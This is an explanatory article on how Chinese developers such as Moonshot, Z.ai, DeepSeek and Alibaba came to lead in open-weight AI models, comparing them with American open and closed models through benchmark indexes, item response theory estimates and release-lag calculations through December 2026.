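# Chinese Leadership in Open-Weight AI Models

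## What open-weight models are and how Chinese firms took the lead

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since mid-2025, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, while the leading American developers have kept their best models closed. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

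A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. After training, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

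*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a gradient from models only their developer can use to models anyone can download. Most of the well-known American models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning customers can reach them only through the developer's app, a licensed host, or an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, while open-source developers, in the strict sense of the term, also publish the training data and the code used to train the model.

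Few developers publish their training data and code along with the weights. *The best Chinese open-weight models* (Williams, 2025) gives Olmo 3 as the leading example of a model whose developer does. Its maker, the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, published the data, the training code and several snapshots from midway through training. The main Chinese firms release only the weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5*, for example, lists downloadable weights but no training data for MiniMax's M2.5. Companies and newspapers call both kinds of release "open source", and People's Daily explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The missing data matters to cautious buyers because without it, Williams reported, nobody can rule out that a model's outputs have been compromised.

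### What a downloader can do

A customer of a closed model sends every request to computers that the developer or its host controls, and the developer decides what the model will refuse, what it costs and when to retire it. A company that downloads the weights takes over those decisions. It can run the model on its own machines, which keeps confidential data in-house, and use the same version for as long as it likes. It can also train the model further on its own examples to produce a derivative model suited to its work.

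The same freedom also allows uses the developer would never approve. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use a downloaded model for cyberattacks. The developer cannot shut the model down or recall the files.

The licences that set the legal limits on using Chinese models grew looser as the models improved. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen2.5 models to research in 2024, and that DeepSeek's V3 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In 2025 Alibaba put Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek put R1 under the MIT License, two standard software licences that allow almost any use, modification and resale. Moonshot's modified MIT License for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue,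 to credit the model.

Hardware is the more serious obstacle. GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights alone fill about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, according to *GLM-5* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. Moonshot stored the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in a more compact four-bit format, which reduced its size to roughly 595 gigabytes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). That is still far more memory than a personal computer has. Williams mentions an enthusiast who ran a compressed version of an earlier Kimi model at home, at half a token per second. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) ran two smaller models on his laptop, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen and a 106-billion-parameter GLM.

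Organisations without a server cluster therefore tend to rent the big open models from a host, much as they would rent a closed one, but they can choose the host. A customer who distrusts a Chinese API can use a Chinese model through another provider. When Artificial Analysis reviewed GLM-5, at least three outside companies were selling access to it at $0.80 to $1 per million input tokens, alongside Z.ai's own service.

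### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish the weights of capable models, and seven companies stand out. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, makes the V3 and R1 models. Moonshot AI, a startup founded in March 2023 whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM series. MiniMax makes the M2 series. It started in late 2021 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to ARY News' *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI*.

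The other three are large companies with older businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has the broadest family of models. Its Qwen3 language models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is better known for its open video and 3D models than for its Hunyuan language models. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, a survey of 19 labs from the summer of 2025, observed that the Hunyuan language models' licences are unusually strict by Chinese standards. At the time of the survey, the phone maker Xiaomi had published only small models under the name MiMo. By January 2026, Artificial Analysis was counting its MiMo-V2-Flash among the leading open-weight models.

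### From Llama to Kimi K2

Chinese developers started out behind. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight family, or borrowed its design. Alibaba released the first model in its own line in April 2023, and DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December. In those early years the labs published weights largely to win recognition and goodwill among programmers, and hardly thought about competing abroad, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a February 2026 newsletter article.

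On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier and had kept it closed. DeepSeek gave away R1's weights, and its chatbot was the first consumer product to show users the full chain of reasoning. The DeepSeek app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any company had before in American stock market history. R1 soon had more likes than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to the site's own *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

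Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the appeal of R1 and V3 to the models being free to download, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs.

Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models openly for well over a year before R1, but R1 prompted firms that had held back to do the same. According to Interconnects, Moonshot, which had offered its K1 and K1.5 models only through an API, turned to open releases after R1, as did StepFun, another startup. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Tencent moved more slowly. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), it first put DeepSeek's model into its own consumer products, tested it there at scale, and stepped up its own open releases from May 2025. Companies such as Xiaomi, which had previously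 only built applications, found that cheap open reasoning models made it practical to train their own.

Chinese labs released a series of open-weight models in July 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, on 11 July. Alibaba followed with large Qwen3 models on 21, 22 and 25 July, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 and a smaller version on 28 July. Alibaba added three compact models by the end of the month. On 30 July Willison wrote that it had become "undeniable" that the best available open-weight models came from Chinese labs. He liked Llama, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models, but thought those from Qwen, Moonshot and Z.ai were much better. His judgement was an experienced user's view of the month's releases and did not rest on a formal test, but later rankings supported it.

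OpenAI answered within a week, releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. Willison found them very impressive, and they gave the United States a serious open model again after Meta's Llama had lost its lead. In mid-December Williams reviewed the main open-weight developers and concluded that gpt-oss-120b was almost certainly the most capable American open model, but that no American open model was as good as the top Chinese ones. By then Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, and DeepSeek had released V3.2 on 1 December.

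### The releases and reports of early 2026

Nearly every leading Chinese lab wanted to release a new flagship model before Chinese New Year on 17 February 2026, and four appeared within three weeks. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the table gives both total and active parameters.

| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
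|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| 12 February | MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 229 billion | 10 billion |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion |

The M2.5 date comes from MiniMax's announcement, and SemiAnalysis matched it to the creation of the download page. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series began with one open-weight model and one proprietary one (Willison, 2026). DeepSeek was rumoured to be releasing V4 before the holiday, and other labs may have hurried because of it. But ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* reported nothing official as of 18 February, and V3.2 was still DeepSeek's current model.

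On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests, Kimi K2.5 took first place among open-weight models on 27 January and lost it to GLM-5 fifteen days later. By 13 February the top five open-weight models were all Chinese, with M2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 tied for third, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). Qwen3.5 then took third place.

Other accounts from that winter used different evidence. Hugging Face, writing on 3 February, measured popularity on its own platform, where more than 113,000 models used Qwen as their base by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama. DeepSeek had more followers there than any other organisation. These figures show that programmers were building on Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of which models were most capable, because a small model that runs on cheap hardware can have thousands of derivatives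 without coming near the top of any capability ranking.

Meinhardt and colleagues based their headline comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. As of 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open model. The brief's table also listed scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where only three of the 22 releases beat gpt-oss-120b. The best Chinese open model was ahead of the best American one on both measures, but the large number of Chinese models ahead of gpt-oss-120b reflected voters' preferences.

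Much of the coverage conflated the claim that Chinese open models beat American open models with the claim that they nearly match the closed frontier, the most capable closed models publicly available at a given date. The two claims need separate evidence. Meinhardt and colleagues blur them in their opening summary, where they write that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts, but distinguish them in the text. Chinese releases led among open models, and the best of them "barely trail" closed models from Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI, which scored slightly higher but close enough for Chatbot Arena to list them all as tied for first place.

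GLM-5's standing against closed models varied with the ranking used. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that on release the model ranked first among open models and eleventh among all models in the text rankings of LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, it was only three points behind the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI World's *GLM-5 is the top performer Open Source model* (2026). Developers emphasized favorable comparisons. Alibaba (2026) presented Qwen3.5 as a rival to the leading frontier models, and SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K2.5 could outperform OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and placed K2.5 behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

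China's lead over American open models also depends on what American companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Google have both released open weights while selling access to much stronger closed models, so China can lead in open models while the United States leads in AI as a whole. The gap between Chinese models and the best closed American models is a better measure of who leads overall, but it keeps changing. In February 2026, Recode China AI estimated that Chinese labs were within three months of the top American models, and in the same few weeks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new model.

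## How far Chinese open models are ahead of American ones

In late November 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. The highest-scoring American one was Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines, with 31. Three other Chinese companies had models that scored above Inkling 2 Small, but only by one to four points. The significance of these gaps depends on how the index works.

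### Averaging a set of tests

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the same tests under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the results. Version 5.0.1 of its index, which it used in November, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
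| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks from a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific work from the command line | 15% |
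| | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, which goes straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the type used in chess, mainly from comparisons of different models' work. To fit it into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which adds 3.75 of the test's 15 possible points.

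The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates separate scores for the index's four categories. His scores for Mistral Large 4 are 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. They average 26, the model's published total. A model with the same total could be much better at coding and much worse at knowledge work, so the index is a poor guide for a buyer who needs a model for one particular job.

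The tests are mainly in English, and the index does not measure how well a model works in Chinese. AI models also do some of the grading. Closed American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase, and Artificial Analysis uses several to limit bias towards models from the same family.

### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Artificial Analysis' index fell from 55 on 23 October 2026 to 46 a month later because the firm had changed the tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the 55 came from version 4.3.2 of the index. Version 5, introduced on 27 October, kept only four of the ten tests unchanged. It dropped three, replaced three with new versions or harder selections of questions, and added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science.

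Artificial Analysis often changes the index because models become too good for its tests. When it introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, version 4.1 moved towards agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve, and gave more weight to tests with private questions, which developers cannot train their models on. Version 5 was the first in which private questions made up most of the index.

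| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (April) | 43 (June) |
| Kimi K3 | 57 (July) | 44 (October) |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 (August) | 32 (November) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 (August) | 20 (November) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (October) | 46 (November) |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on its release in October, 11 points more than the 44 that the older Kimi K3 scored on the same version of the benchmark (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). Kimi K3 had scored 57 on its release in July, but on an earlier version, so the two release scores are not directly comparable.

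No fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones, because each model's score falls by a different amount. The order can change too. Kimi K2.6 was two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April but one point behind in June, on version 4.1. Raschka therefore stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and ranks models on one version at a time.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

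The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with changing tests in another way. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the test's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above 50%.

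Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two tests with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a gentle slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A steep test separates models of similar ability well when they are near its difficulty, but poorly when they are far above or below it, since they all score close to 100% or 0%.

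Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the scores of many models on many tests, looking for values that would make those scores likely. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. If one model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is probably harder, and Epoch can use that difference to put models tested on only one of the two on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach and used it to follow progress over several years, longer than any single test can.

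The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For every other model, it reports an average estimate and a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so it fits poorly when a model is excellent at coding and mediocre at everything else. Epoch requires only four scores between 10% and 90% to include a model, so some estimates rest on few tests.

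Artificial Analysis has since built a similar scale, the Progress Index, by applying item response theory to its own tests. Its units are also different, so a Progress Index score of 337, an ECI of 148 and an Intelligence Index score of 46 cannot be compared directly.

### The lead in February 2026

In February 2026 the best American open-weight model was still OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI published these estimates for it and four Chinese models:

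| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | 143.9 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |

Kimi K2.5 was 7.4 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. That lead corresponds to expected scores of about 64% against 28% on a test like ARC-AGI, and about 56% against 41% on a test like WeirdML.

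American open models are also months behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated slightly below an update of R1 that DeepSeek had released ten weeks earlier. Going by the central estimates, Chinese firms had passed the level of the best American open model by May 2025, and eight months later no American firm had released a better open model than gpt-oss-120b.

The intervals overlap, though. The range for gpt-oss-120b goes up to 148.0 and the range for Kimi K2.5 goes down to 145.1, so the American model could in principle be stronger. But Epoch would have to have underestimated gpt-oss-120b and overestimated Kimi K2.5 by a good deal, and intervals can overlap even when the evidence for a difference is fairly strong.

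A rough calculation shows how strong it is here. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference between Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b would run from about −0.5 to 16 points, which only just includes zero. The errors are probably not independent. Most intervals in Epoch's table reach about twice as far above the estimate as below it, which suggests that the models share some uncertainty about the upper end of the scale. Shared errors move both models in the same direction and leave the difference between them more certain. (The intervals also seem to come from an earlier version of Epoch's method, because GPT-5 has one, and under the current method it would be fixed at 150.)

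Kimi K2.5 was therefore very probably better than gpt-oss-120b, and GLM-5 probably was too. The 1.4-point gap between the R1 update and gpt-oss-120b is too small to rank them. The ECI scores also can't reliably rank Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which the Intelligence Index put in the opposite order.

Several other Chinese models had higher estimates than gpt-oss-120b, including Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They strengthen the case somewhat, but less than independent comparisons would, because they are all compared with the same estimate for gpt-oss-120b. If that estimate is too low, every comparison exaggerates the Chinese lead.

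### First place from April to November

The Chinese lead grew in the spring. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all appeared in the second half of April. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the Kimi and MiMo models shared first place among open-weight models with 54 points, and V4 Pro followed with 52. The ten best open-weight models were all Chinese. The two best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American.

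Epoch gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. This interval no longer overlapped with that of gpt-oss-120b, so by April the best Chinese open model was clearly ahead of OpenAI's model from the previous August. Epoch's table has no score for Gemma 4 31B, so it doesn't show how far Kimi K2.6 was ahead of the newest American open model.

Z.ai took the lead in June with GLM-5.2. The model scored 51 points, seven more than MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tied for second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). It scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 at the same size, so all the improvement came from better training or from letting the model work longer on each task. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

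Moonshot responded in July with Kimi K3, which scored 57. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported that the company published the weights on 27 July. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached 60, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* still listed it as proprietary. Its weights were available by November.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October. It scored 55, ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Meta's new Muse Wonder, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The model was at first available only through Moonshot's own services, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it a "soon-to-be" open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as promised.

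First place among open-weight models changed several times in 2026, but only from one Chinese company to another. Over the same period, it became common for companies to launch a model before releasing its weights. This makes rankings harder to interpret, because the press can rank a model first among open-weight models when nobody outside the company can download it.

### One company or many

By 22 November the ranking was quite different from the all-Chinese top ten of April. The scores below come from the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, and use version 5.0.1 of the index.

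| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
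| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 | 27 billion | not listed |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | 18 | 375 billion | 23 billion |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
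| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | United States | 14 | 120 billion | 12 billion |

The comparison has one model from each developer and none from OpenAI, Google or Meta, so it is not a complete ranking, but it shows that only Moonshot had a large lead. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 points ahead of the next Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4, which was only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. Without Moonshot, China would still have had the best open-weight model, but by a margin small enough for a single new release to reverse. Hy4 was not yet listed in the 17 November edition of Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, where DeepSeek was second and the margin without Moonshot was two points.

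China's advantage was clearer in the number of capable developers. Six of the seven highest-scoring models came from six different Chinese companies. The other was American, and the next American model, Beam 1.0, scored 13 points lower. If one of the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, others could take its place, whereas the American position in November depended on one startup.

Size explains part of Moonshot's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost five times as many total parameters as Inkling 2 Small and six times as many active ones, so it needs far more hardware. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a fairer comparison because it is almost the same size as Inkling 2 Small, and it was only two points ahead. Inkling 2 Small was also within a point of GLM-5.3, which has more than twice as many active parameters.

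### Ergo and MiniMax-M4

The United States and China each gained a strong new model in the first days of December. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. On 3 December, Ergo scored 323 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, against 337 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis places all its tests on that scale by difficulty, but a reader cannot convert the 14-point gap into an expected difference in test scores without knowing how steeply scores on each test rise along the scale.

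Individual tests give a better idea of the difference. Amazon (2026) published these results, most of them from its own runs:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 51.3 |

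Ergo was close behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding and office workflows, well behind in science, and ahead on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon considers these tasks its most objective measure because it kept them out of training. But they come from Amazon's own businesses, so a model Amazon designed for similar work may well have an advantage on them.

Terminal-Bench-Science also has a large effect on the Intelligence Index. It makes up 15% of the index, so a lead of about 33 points on the test adds about five points to the total. If Artificial Analysis got results similar to Amazon's, about a third of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 15-point lead over Inkling 2 Small in November came from this test. A company that wants a model for writing software would see a much smaller gap.

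Other rankings put Ergo lower. On the Agent Arena Index, which compares models on agentic tasks, it ranked fourth among open models with a score of 1,108, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small (EconoTimes, *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108*, 2026). Inkling 2 Small was better at general conversation. These results make Ergo the strongest American open-weight model for most kinds of work, though its lead is small in some of them.

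MiniMax launched M4 the same week. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion total parameters, about as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 66 billion active ones. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists a score of 47 on version 5.0.2 of the index, which includes a newer edition of Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores 47 on that version. MiniMax's previous model, M3, scores 19, although it was joint second among open-weight models in June.

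M4 was not yet an open-weight model in early December. MiniMax planned to publish the weights within weeks, once it and outside evaluators had finished safety tests, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). If it does, two Chinese companies will share a lead that only Moonshot had in November.

M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same total score but different strengths. M4 scored 33% on FrontierCode against Kimi's 25%, while Kimi scored 68% on Terminal-Bench against M4's 56%, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max also scored slightly higher than Kimi on FrontierCode, at 28% and 26%. Qwen4 Max may not count towards the open-weight lead, since Alibaba offered its earlier Qwen3-Max only through an API.

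### Small models

The ranking of small models matters more to people who download models but don't have a server cluster. Alibaba did especially well in this category in the summer. Its Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August, one point behind GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Those two models have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, respectively. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

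The harder tests in version 5 made the difference between small and large models visible again. Qwen3.8 27B's score dropped to 20, which was 12 points below GLM-5.3's. It still beat two much larger American models, Beam 1.0 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

On 20 November, Thinking Machines released an American rival, Inkling 2 Mini, which also scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times to get more use out of fewer parameters. Artificial Analysis found that no model with as few active parameters scored higher. By the end of November, small Chinese models had no lead on the index over the best small American model.

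## How far open models trail the best closed models

The best closed models are still ahead of all the open ones. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most people find a point difference hard to interpret, so researchers often measure the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because researchers use different tests and different rules for when an open model has caught up.

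### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag at release for the main open-weight models released since May 2024. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

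The lag can also be measured on any later day. If s(t) is the best open-weight score by day t, and T(s) is the first day a closed model scored s or more, then

lag on day t = t − T(s(t))

Until a better open model comes out, s(t) and T(s(t)) stay the same, so the lag grows by a day every day. By 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) wrongly gave 93 days instead of 64 as the time Kimi took to reach the American model's level.

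Here are five of the release-day lags:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model that set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

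(Raschka names the closed model for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. For the other three, the table gives the model that came out on the day his figure points back to.)

These figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about as close to the closed frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026. They also leave out how much the lag grows between releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If no better open model had come out in between, the lag would have grown from 95 days to almost 195 before dropping to 64. Someone who always uses the best open model is therefore further behind most of the time than the release-day figures suggest.

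By 3 December, the lag behind the best closed models was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, 84 more than for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka put the leading American and Chinese open models about three months apart. This gap is the time closed models took to improve from Ergo's level to Kimi's. It doesn't mean Amazon was three months behind Moonshot, since Ergo's weights came out only 27 days after Kimi's.

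### Averages over months and years

The lag measured from a single release depends on its timing, so Epoch AI averaged the lag over a longer period. In October 2025 it plotted the best open and best closed ECI scores over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. From January 2023 onwards, open models were 3.5 months behind on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

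In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

This result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly better." ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and re-estimated all the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

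Kimi K2.5's lag depends heavily on which rule is used. Its ECI was 148.2 when it came out on 27 January 2026, and GPT-5 had reached 150 on 7 August 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.5 had not caught up with GPT-5, so it was at least 173 days behind. But the 1.8-point difference is well within the margin of error. If the two models count as level, the lag starts only when a closed model moved clearly ahead of Kimi K2.5. If the first to do so was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, the lag was 70 days.

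Raschka uses the stricter rule, so his figures are better compared with Epoch's six-month gap than with its four-month one. The comparison is still inexact because Epoch's average includes the days between releases, while Raschka measures the gap only on release days.

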